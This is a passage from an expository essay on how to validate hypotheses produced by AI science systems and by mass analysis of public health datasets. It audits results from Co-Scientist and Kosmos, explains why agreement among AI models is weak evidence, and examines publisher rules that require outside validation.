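| Leukemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | Experts picked three from a ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | Experts picked three top-ranked hypotheses | 3 | 2 |

The team also tested seven drug combinations in two leukemia cell lines. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in one line, but in the other they sometimes worked against each other.

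Six of the 11 tests succeeded, a rate of 55%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 83% and there is no comparison rate. Many drugs harm cultured cancer cells at some dose. The oncologists' choices may account for some of Co-Scientist's success, and oncologists working without it might have done as well. A fairer test would mix Co-Scientist's proposals with drugs that experts had picked without it and drugs drawn at random from the same list of 2,300. The people running the experiment would not know the source of each drug.

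Some of the successes were also likely before any testing. One was binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug that doctors had already tried in leukemia patients, with limited benefit in those whose disease had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist's new suggestion was to give it at the start of treatment. Testing the drug on cell lines shows that it can kill leukemia cells but provides little evidence about whether it would help patients at that stage.

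The most novel success, a compound called KIRA6, looks weaker when one considers all the cells tested. Gottweis and colleagues measured the concentration that produced half the maximum inhibition, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nM) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
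| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

The paper emphasizes the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and TK6. But two of the four leukemia lines were less sensitive than the comparison cells, and a third was only slightly more sensitive. KG-1a gave the best of four results, so the winner's curse applies. KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukemia cells, as the team suggests. Another laboratory could test this on such cells from other patients.

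Gottweis and colleagues ran the leukemia experiments three times, but they do not describe any laboratory outside the project repeating them. They call their validation preliminary and say that large-scale experimental validation is infeasible. Nature Asia reports in a press release on both systems that the proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

The step described as validation in both papers therefore resembles the discovery stage of a genetic study. It is still a fairer test than searching existing data, because each system had to select its drugs before anyone had the results.

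Researchers also asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria. They already had an unpublished answer from their own experiments. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses, matched it. The unpublished result served as held-out data, so checking the hypothesis required no new experiments. One match can't show how often the system is right, but laboratories with a backlog of unpublished results could run many such tests, provided they chose the questions before seeing the system's answers and included experiments that had found nothing.

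### Rechecking three claims from Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyzes datasets and writes up its findings. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three of its hypotheses about radiation. They recalculated each result and compared it with what randomly chosen genes would give. They judged one hypothesis supported, one uncertain and one false.

Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. A test in 16 cell lines supported this for CDO1 but not for OGT. CDO1 activity had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. OGT did no better than many random genes.

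Even that half is less secure than it seems. If the data cover 20,000 genes, 0.39% is about 78 genes. A system that scanned all 20,000 for a good predictor could easily have found one as good as CDO1 by chance. If Kosmos picked CDO1 for biological reasons before looking at the correlation, the result is much stronger evidence. Only a record of what Kosmos tried could show which happened.

Kosmos's hypothesis that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy remains uncertain. In 248 patients, a score based on these genes put pairs of patients in the right order 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of random 12-gene scores did as well. But 37% of random scores did at least as well when measured by how steeply the risk rises with the score. The 12 genes may simply reflect how fast a tumor is growing, which many sets of genes can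 do.

Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps to prevent cancer. The audit found a correlation of −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction, and 75.6% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least that strong. However, there were only four cell lines. Four values can fall in 24 different orders, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance in 2 of 24 cases, or 8.3%, and no result could have reached the 0.05 threshold. Kosmos had no good evidence for its claim, but the audit had almost no power to refute it, so "unsupported" would be a better verdict than "false".

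Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos. Their audit could reveal that an association was no stronger than chance would produce, but it could not test whether an association holds in other cells or patients. If CDO1 correlated with the response in those 16 cell lines only by chance, recalculating the correlation would find it again. Such a check is not a replication, but it is worth doing first because it is cheap and can save the cost of an experiment.

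### Confirming a result before publication

Experiments are also expensive in animal research. In 2017 Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher at McGill University, and Malcolm Macleod, a neurologist at the University of Edinburgh, proposed in *Nature* that papers on animal studies of ways to treat or prevent disease include confirmation of their findings (excerpted in Price, *A New Type of Research Paper Proposed*, 2017). Researchers would explore freely, then have an independent laboratory test the central hypothesis in a large, rigorous experiment. According to Times Higher Education's *Animal study papers ‘should include independent confirmation’* (2017), this experiment would adopt many of the practices of a clinical trial. Mogil and Macleod suggested a significance threshold such as 0.01 for it.

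The main objections to requiring a confirmatory experiment are cost and delay. The experiment uses more animals, and a small laboratory may struggle to pay for it or to find a partner. It also delays a finding that others could be using. The delay is proportionally greater for an AI system, because Co-Scientist took two days to produce its hypothesis about bacteria, while an animal study can take months.

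Mogil and Macleod argue that only the main claim needs this treatment. According to McGill's *No publication without confirmation*, they worry that tightening the rules for every experiment would reduce false positives but could also make research less efficient and less creative. Suppose a paper reports 12 experiments, each with two groups of 10 animals, for a total of 240. To have 80% power to detect a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) at a threshold of 0.01, an experiment needs about 40 animals in each group. Running all 12 experiments at that size would take 960 animals. Adding one confirmatory experiment of that size to the original 12 would bring the total to 320.

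That one experiment is also more informative than the others. By the posterior-odds formula, a success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80 (power of 0.8 divided by the threshold of 0.01). An experiment with 10 animals in each group has about 40% power to detect the same effect, so a success at the 0.05 threshold multiplies the odds by only 8.

Mogil and Macleod wanted laboratories that specialize in confirmation to run these experiments and to earn fees, authorship or both, whatever the result. For treatments that might soon be given to people, they proposed a further study to see how widely the effect applies. A rule that covers only major claims leaves many minor ones unchecked. This is tolerable if the paper labels them as preliminary, as the 2007 working group wanted for unreplicated genetic associations.

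Psychologists have tried something similar on a larger scale. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* on a project in which four laboratories each contributed four new findings. The laboratory that made a finding first confirmed it in about 1,500 people. All four laboratories then tried to replicate it, again with about 1,500 people each. Of the 64 replication attempts, 86% gave a significant result in the expected direction. When one laboratory tested another's finding, the effect was on average 97% as large as in the original. Protzko and colleagues attributed this success to large samples, preregistration and openness about methods.

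The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The paper stated that the researchers had preregistered its analyses, but they had done so only for the individual experiments, not for the analysis behind the main claim that these practices lead to high replicability. Critics also pointed out that the researchers had originally set out to study whether effects shrink as researchers keep testing them. The editors concluded that the researchers had chosen some outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The researchers agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement about preregistration, but disputed the other criticisms.

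The retraction removes support for the claim that the 16 findings replicated because of the laboratories' methods, but it doesn't mean that they failed to replicate. The project had no comparison group of findings produced in the ordinary way, so another possible explanation is that the researchers chose effects that were easy to reproduce. Anyone who runs a similar trial with AI-generated hypotheses should preregister the overall success rate and how they will calculate it, as well as each experiment.

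Such replication is feasible because psychologists can run many experiments online with the same materials, so a second laboratory can repeat a study for roughly the cost of recruiting participants. Few experiments on animals or cells are as easy to repeat.

### Why agreement between AI systems is weak evidence

Asking other AI systems whether a hypothesis is true costs far less than running an experiment, but systems trained on the same papers can make the same mistakes. Suppose a model labels 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims as true. One such label multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. If five such models all label the claim as true, the odds are multiplied by 1,024 if their errors are independent, but only by four if they always make the same errors.

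Real models fall somewhere in between. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 language models the problems addressed in recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, possibly because companies now use similar designs and training data. Switching to another company's model may therefore add little independence. Models that reason before answering produced more varied ideas, but those ideas can still rest on the same faulty literature.

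Every model also proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, less often than the scientists did. A panel of such models might be slow to suggest that a popular effect doesn't exist.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) traces this problem to publication bias. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear to succeed, but when other teams repeated 100 studies, only about 36% replicated. These figures are rough, and Chauhan's estimate of how much AI systems amplify the bias rests on assumed values, but the basic argument is sound. Two AI systems trained on the psychiatric literature of 2010 would have learned from the same hundreds of papers on the serotonin transporter gene and depression, so their agreement would have given researchers no information beyond what psychiatrists had already published.

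More studies do not remove an error that all of them share. In a simulation, Bao and colleagues treated each reported result as

reported effect = true effect + shared bias + individual error

Averaging many studies shrinks their individual errors but not the bias they share. If the typical individual error is 0.2 and the shared bias is 0.1, averaging 100 studies reduces the individual error to 0.02 and leaves the bias at 0.1. The average looks very precise but is wrong. GIANT's estimates for height went wrong in much the same way, even though people ran all 79 of its studies. The simulation shows that AI systems could cause this problem, but it doesn't measure how large their shared bias is.

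A second AI system can still check the code and references directly and catch some errors, such as a bug or a citation that doesn't support the claim, but it cannot supply evidence from an experiment that nobody has run.

### Using a model's judgment to choose experiments

Even without new evidence of its own, a model might predict which hypotheses will hold up. Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), using published results from genome-wide association studies, tests of drug effects on cancer cells, and experiments that disable genes in such cells. Most of the team works at Edison Scientific, which employs several of Robin's developers.

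In the genetic part, a typical hypothesis was that a certain allele raises a certain trait. A hypothesis counted as supported if the held-out study had found an effect in the predicted direction with P below 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, and half of the hypotheses were supported. The model received up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was supported.

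Averaged over the three areas, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rank a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. But their stated probabilities were poor. Igoe and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that. On the whole, the models were underconfident, and they tended to change their estimates too much in response to each new piece of evidence.

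Training on thousands of similar cases helped, and the team's best model had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time. Much of this skill did not carry over to new subjects. When the researchers trained a model on the two kinds of cell experiment and tested it on genetic associations, it kept only 26% of the performance measured by the Brier score. A laboratory in a field with few reliable results to train on might therefore benefit less.

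The results are also a limited measure of whether a model can recognize a true association. "Held-out" here means only that the researchers left the target result out of the evidence they showed the model. The genetic results came from a public catalog, so the model may have seen them in training. A true association could also count as unsupported because the study was too small for it to reach genome-wide significance.

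Ranking hypotheses could make experiments more productive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and a laboratory can test only 100. If it chooses at random, it will test about 10 true ones. If it instead tests the 100 that a model ranks highest, and the model ranks the true hypothesis above the false one in 75% of true-false pairs, it will test about 32 true ones (assuming that the model's scores for true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width). Being in the top 100 multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by about four, whereas a successful replication at the 0.05 threshold with 80% power multiplies them by 16. About 68 of the 100 would still be false, and the laboratory would need the experiments to identify them.

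## Publisher rules that require outside validation

In 2024 and 2025, several publishers tightened their rules for studies that report associations in public health datasets. Some now require authors to support such a finding with other evidence, much as genetics journals did for candidate genes. These publishers face many more papers than the genetics journals did, and AI tools may have helped to produce them.

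### Formulaic papers from one survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and tests about 10,000 people in the United States every two years. Anyone can download the data, and free software loads them into statistical programs. The latest release has over 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would have P-values below 0.05.

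*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single predictor to a health condition, published between January 2014 and October 9, 2024. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in just over nine months of 2024. The search required certain words in the title, so it probably missed many others.

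Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant association, and none corrected for the predictors that other teams had tested. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 P-values as one set and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for correlated tests. Only 13 associations remained significant.

That number depends heavily on the correction method. With 28 tests, Benjamini–Yekutieli requires P-values about four times smaller than Benjamini–Hochberg. All 28 associations would have passed under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the largest P-value was 0.044. But 28 includes only the tests that Suchak and colleagues found in print. If researchers had tried 700 predictors and found nothing significant for the other 672, at most 12 associations would pass even under Benjamini–Hochberg.

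Thirteen of the 28 P-values were between 0.02 and 0.05. If all the associations were real and each study had 80% power, only about four should have been in that range.

Researchers also chose which survey years to use. Fourteen of the papers were about an index of inflammation calculated from blood cell counts, and ten of these left out some years for which NHANES had data. Two teams linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020.

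*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that had the same predictor and outcome as at least one other. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. All six used data from the same survey, so they do not count as replications of one another.

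Repetition can make a weak finding look well established. Three of the papers addressed the question that Fa and Culjak gave to their two AI agents, and reported that people with less vitamin D in their blood are more likely to be depressed. A fourth NHANES study adjusted for diet quality and access to food, and the association disappeared. According to Maupin and colleagues, the three simpler papers had a total of 30 citations, while the more careful one had two.

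### How strong the evidence of AI use is

The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial. Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI-written text or find out how the researchers worked. They inferred AI use from the timing, the repetitive designs and the ease of feeding NHANES into automated software. The timing fits only partly, because the count had already jumped in 2022 and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. A script can also test thousands of pairs without a language model.

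Career incentives probably mattered too. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a primary author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. If new tools alone explained the growth, it should have been spread across more countries.

Maupin and colleagues showed that AI could at least have helped. They had language models rewrite three published NHANES papers and alter the numbers, which took about two hours per paper, including manual corrections. A leading plagiarism detector found no source that matched more than 5% of any new text, a level editors usually ignore. The test did not measure how many real papers people had produced this way.

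In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 36 health datasets. They used each dataset's publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast its counts for 2023 to 2025. Nine datasets, including NHANES, UK Biobank and FinnGen, exceeded their forecasts by more than chance would explain. Papers mentioning these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. Genomics papers, the comparison group, increased only 1.4-fold.

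Titles also became more alike. Among papers based on CDC WONDER, a US government mortality database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

The 11,577 extra papers are not all false or written by AI. UK Biobank, for example, released new kinds of data during this period, which would have led to more papers anyway. Spick and colleagues suspect paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell authorship, but acknowledge they cannot distinguish paper mills from individuals working with a language model. The publishers' rules are therefore a trial of outside validation when hypotheses are easy to generate, whether or not AI generated them.

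### What the publishers require

The first rules concerned Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genetic variants to infer causes. If variants that raise LDL cholesterol also raise the risk of heart disease, cholesterol probably contributes to the disease. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation because a disease cannot change the variants a person inherited, and those variants are less likely to be linked to diet or income.

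In the two-sample version, researchers take the variants' effects on the suspected cause from one genome-wide study and their effects on the disease from another. Each study supplies half of the data for a single test, so despite its name, the method tests a claim only once. Because many genome-wide studies have published their results, anyone can run the analysis online in minutes.

About 100 Mendelian randomization papers a year appeared in the mid-2010s, and over 3,000 appeared in 2023. In *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*, Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024) advised editors to reject any paper whose only evidence was a two-sample analysis. They argued that such results are in effect already published, because websites list them for every available combination of cause and disease. The editors of *PLOS Genetics* then published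 their own guidance in *Expectations for papers performing Mendelian randomization analyses* (Williams, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

Other rules apply to studies of drug safety. The US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) contains 31.8 million reports of suspected side effects and medication errors. In a disproportionality analysis, researchers check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others. Reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many people took the drug without a problem, so the analysis cannot measure the risk of a side effect. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* describes one paper that listed pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition.

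The main rules are as follows:

| Publisher or journal | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | July 2024 | Mendelian randomization studies need independent validation |
| Frontiers | May 2025 | All studies of health datasets need independent external validation |
| *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* | July 2025 | No disproportionality studies of FAERS or similar databases unless the editors invite them |
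| PLOS | September 2025 (announced) | Studies of public databases must meet common standards on the research question and the age of the data |

Frontiers had good reason to act, because its journals had published 22% of the papers that Suchak and colleagues found and 29% of the redundant ones.

*About Frontiers in Pharmacology* requires work that mainly analyzes public data to include "appropriate validation," a phrase that leaves room for interpretation. It also requires disproportionality studies to include a systematic review, a thorough analysis of the reported cases, or both. A more specific Frontiers call for papers, *Advancing cancer research through Mendelian randomization methodologies*, accepts a reanalysis of existing data only if the authors add experimental validation or introduce a new method and validate it in an independent dataset. These kinds of evidence are not interchangeable,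 because a laboratory experiment usually does not test the association itself.

PLOS's own announcement does not mention outside validation, though it asks authors for a standard reporting checklist for observational studies. According to DocCheck's *Demokratisierung der Wissenschaft oder Beibehaltung exzellenter Standards*, PLOS editors automatically reject papers based on public datasets unless the authors have done additional work to show their results are robust. Institut Pasteur's *Les éditeurs sévissent face aux réutilisations inappropriées de bases de données publiques* (2025) reports that the changes at PLOS and Frontiers led to automatic rejection of the great majority of such papers.

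### Early results

*Frontiers in Pharmacology* published more than 120 FAERS studies in 2024. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at Frontiers, told Retraction Watch in 2025 that the journal had rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024 and published nine since updating its guidelines in 2025.

The two counts cover different periods, so they do not give an acceptance rate. Editors must have rejected many of the 739 for reasons other than the validation rule, because until May 2025 the rule applied only to Mendelian randomization, and FAERS contains no genetic data.

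The figures show that the journal is filtering submissions, but not that the nine published findings are true. A journal that rejected papers at random could report the same numbers. To find out whether the filter works, researchers could test claims from both accepted and rejected papers in separate medical records, without knowing which group each claim came from. If the accepted claims replicated more often, the rule would be selecting for accuracy.

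Maupin and colleagues suspect that publishers' actions have diverted weak papers to other journals instead of reducing their number. The total for the nine datasets was still far above the forecast in 2025, which is consistent with this. But most of the rules date from mid-2025 or later, and many of that year's papers must have been submitted before then. Spick and colleagues found that growth sped up in 2025 for two newer targets, CDC WONDER and the commercial medical records network TriNetX, but saw no sign that anyone was abandoning the older ones.

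These data count papers by dataset, so they cannot show whether papers rejected by one journal were published in another. Frontiers could measure this by using titles and author names to search for the 739 papers it rejected. If most of those papers were published elsewhere, as happened with weak candidate-gene papers, even a very effective filter at one publisher would do little to improve the literature.

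### Choosing a dataset that agrees

A requirement for outside validation has a more basic weakness when the validation data are public. Authors can try several datasets and report only the one that supports their claim. Suppose a claim is false, and a dataset counts as validating it if P is below 0.05 with an effect in the original direction. Suppose also that each test would have 80% power if the claim were true, and that the tests are independent:

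| How authors choose the validation | Chance that a false claim passes | A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset and analysis, named in advance | 2.5% | 32 |
| Best of five datasets | 12% | 8 |
| Best of five datasets, each analyzed in four ways | 40% | 2.5 |

(The first figure is 32 instead of the earlier 16 because the effect must also be in the original direction.)

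Nobody knows how often authors select their validation data this way. But 10 of the 14 papers on the inflammation index used only some of the available years, so researchers in this field already make similar choices within one dataset.

Authors can also satisfy the rule with only one validation dataset by starting with more hypotheses. A script that tests 10,000 false associations in NHANES will find about 500 with P below 0.05. If the authors look up all 500 in one other public dataset, 12 or 13 will pass. They can then write a paper on each, with a genuine external validation and no mention of the other 9,987 tests. The rule multiplies the number of tests needed for each false finding by 40, but that deters few people if a computer can run the extra tests overnight. Genome-wide studies guard against this with a strict discovery threshold, but none of the new publisher rules described here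 sets one.

Confounding is a problem even when authors choose their validation data honestly. The link between vitamin D and depression, for example, would probably appear in a second survey too. Stender and colleagues describe a related case, in which a new form of Mendelian randomization applied to UK Biobank suggested that vitamin D reduces deaths. The method also implied that vitamin D affects a person's age and chromosomal sex, which is impossible. These negative controls exposed an error that the same method could easily have repeated in another dataset. *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* retracted one of the resulting papers and published a corrected version that found no effect.

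### Other remedies

Suchak and colleagues recommend that journals appoint statistical reviewers and reject formulaic papers before peer review. They also want researchers to use all the available data unless they can justify using a subset. In the University of Surrey's *AI tools may be weakening the quality of published research, study warns* (2025), Suchak said her team was not trying to block access to data or the use of AI. These checks should catch careless work, but a reviewer cannot tell from one well-written paper how many failed analyses preceded it.

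Checklists have the same limitation. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* introduced one for studies of public data, partly to prevent duplicate papers and the misuse of statistics. A checklist makes omissions easier to spot, but authors fill it in themselves, and a language model can help them.

Data providers know more than journals do about who is analyzing what. Suchak and colleagues suggest that providers give each project a number that its papers must cite. Spick and colleagues go further, proposing controlled access with mandatory preregistration. This would partly reverse the data-sharing policy that made replication easier in genetics. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices*, point out that open data help others to detect fraud but also supply the raw material for mass-produced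 papers.

Requiring researchers to apply for data makes a difference only if the application records their hypothesis and somebody later compares that hypothesis with the paper. Two of the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues flagged, a Chinese survey of aging and a US collection of intensive-care records, already require researchers to apply or show credentials, and TriNetX requires an institutional license.

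A stronger remedy is for a third party to hold the validation data. Authors would register each analysis in advance, and the data holder would run it once and publish the result. In the example above, the authors would have to submit all 500 associations for validation, and readers would see that only 12 or 13 had passed, about as many as chance would produce. The data holder could also set a stricter threshold to correct for the number of claims.

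NHANES would suit this arrangement because it recruits new participants for each survey. The agency that runs it could keep each new release private for a year and use it only to test registered claims. This would delay access for everyone else, and someone would have to pay for the staff. It would also not remove biases that all the surveys share. One survey covers only about 10,000 people, so it would contain about ten cases of a condition that affects one person in 1,000.

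### Rare outcomes

The main objection to requiring validation for every study is that there may be no second dataset with enough cases when a side effect is rare or a drug is new. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital who has studied the surge in FAERS papers, estimates that 60–70% of changes to drug labels after a drug goes on sale come from databases like FAERS. He gives the example of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug. A disproportionality analysis suggested it might raise the risk of bladder cancer, further studies supported the link, and the drug's label changed. A strict validation rule could have delayed publication of the first warning.

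In a comment below Retraction Watch's article, Liu Wei of Zhengzhou University, whose team has published seven FAERS studies, argued against halting such research. He proposed that reviewers instead require a clear question, a comparison with the drug's existing label and enough reports to support each warning.

Defenders of the rules can reply that false warnings also do harm. Khouri says that patients sometimes stop taking a drug after reading about a possible danger, and that investigators may waste money following up a meaningless signal. Regulators can search FAERS whether or not a journal publishes the analysis. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* can also make exceptions by inviting a study. In New York University's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, Rumi Chunara, a researcher there who sometimes uses public data, calls the policies reasonable.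 She says that checklists take a lot of time but improve the work.

This reply is convincing for common conditions, where a second dataset usually exists, but much less so for rare ones. The 2007 working group in genetics accepted other evidence when there were no more patients to study. The review of reported cases that *Frontiers in Pharmacology* requires could provide such evidence. If several patients developed a rare reaction soon after starting a drug, recovered when they stopped and relapsed when they took it again, their records would be better evidence than another disproportionality analysis. A journal could publish such a finding as a preliminary warning and state that nobody has yet confirmed it.
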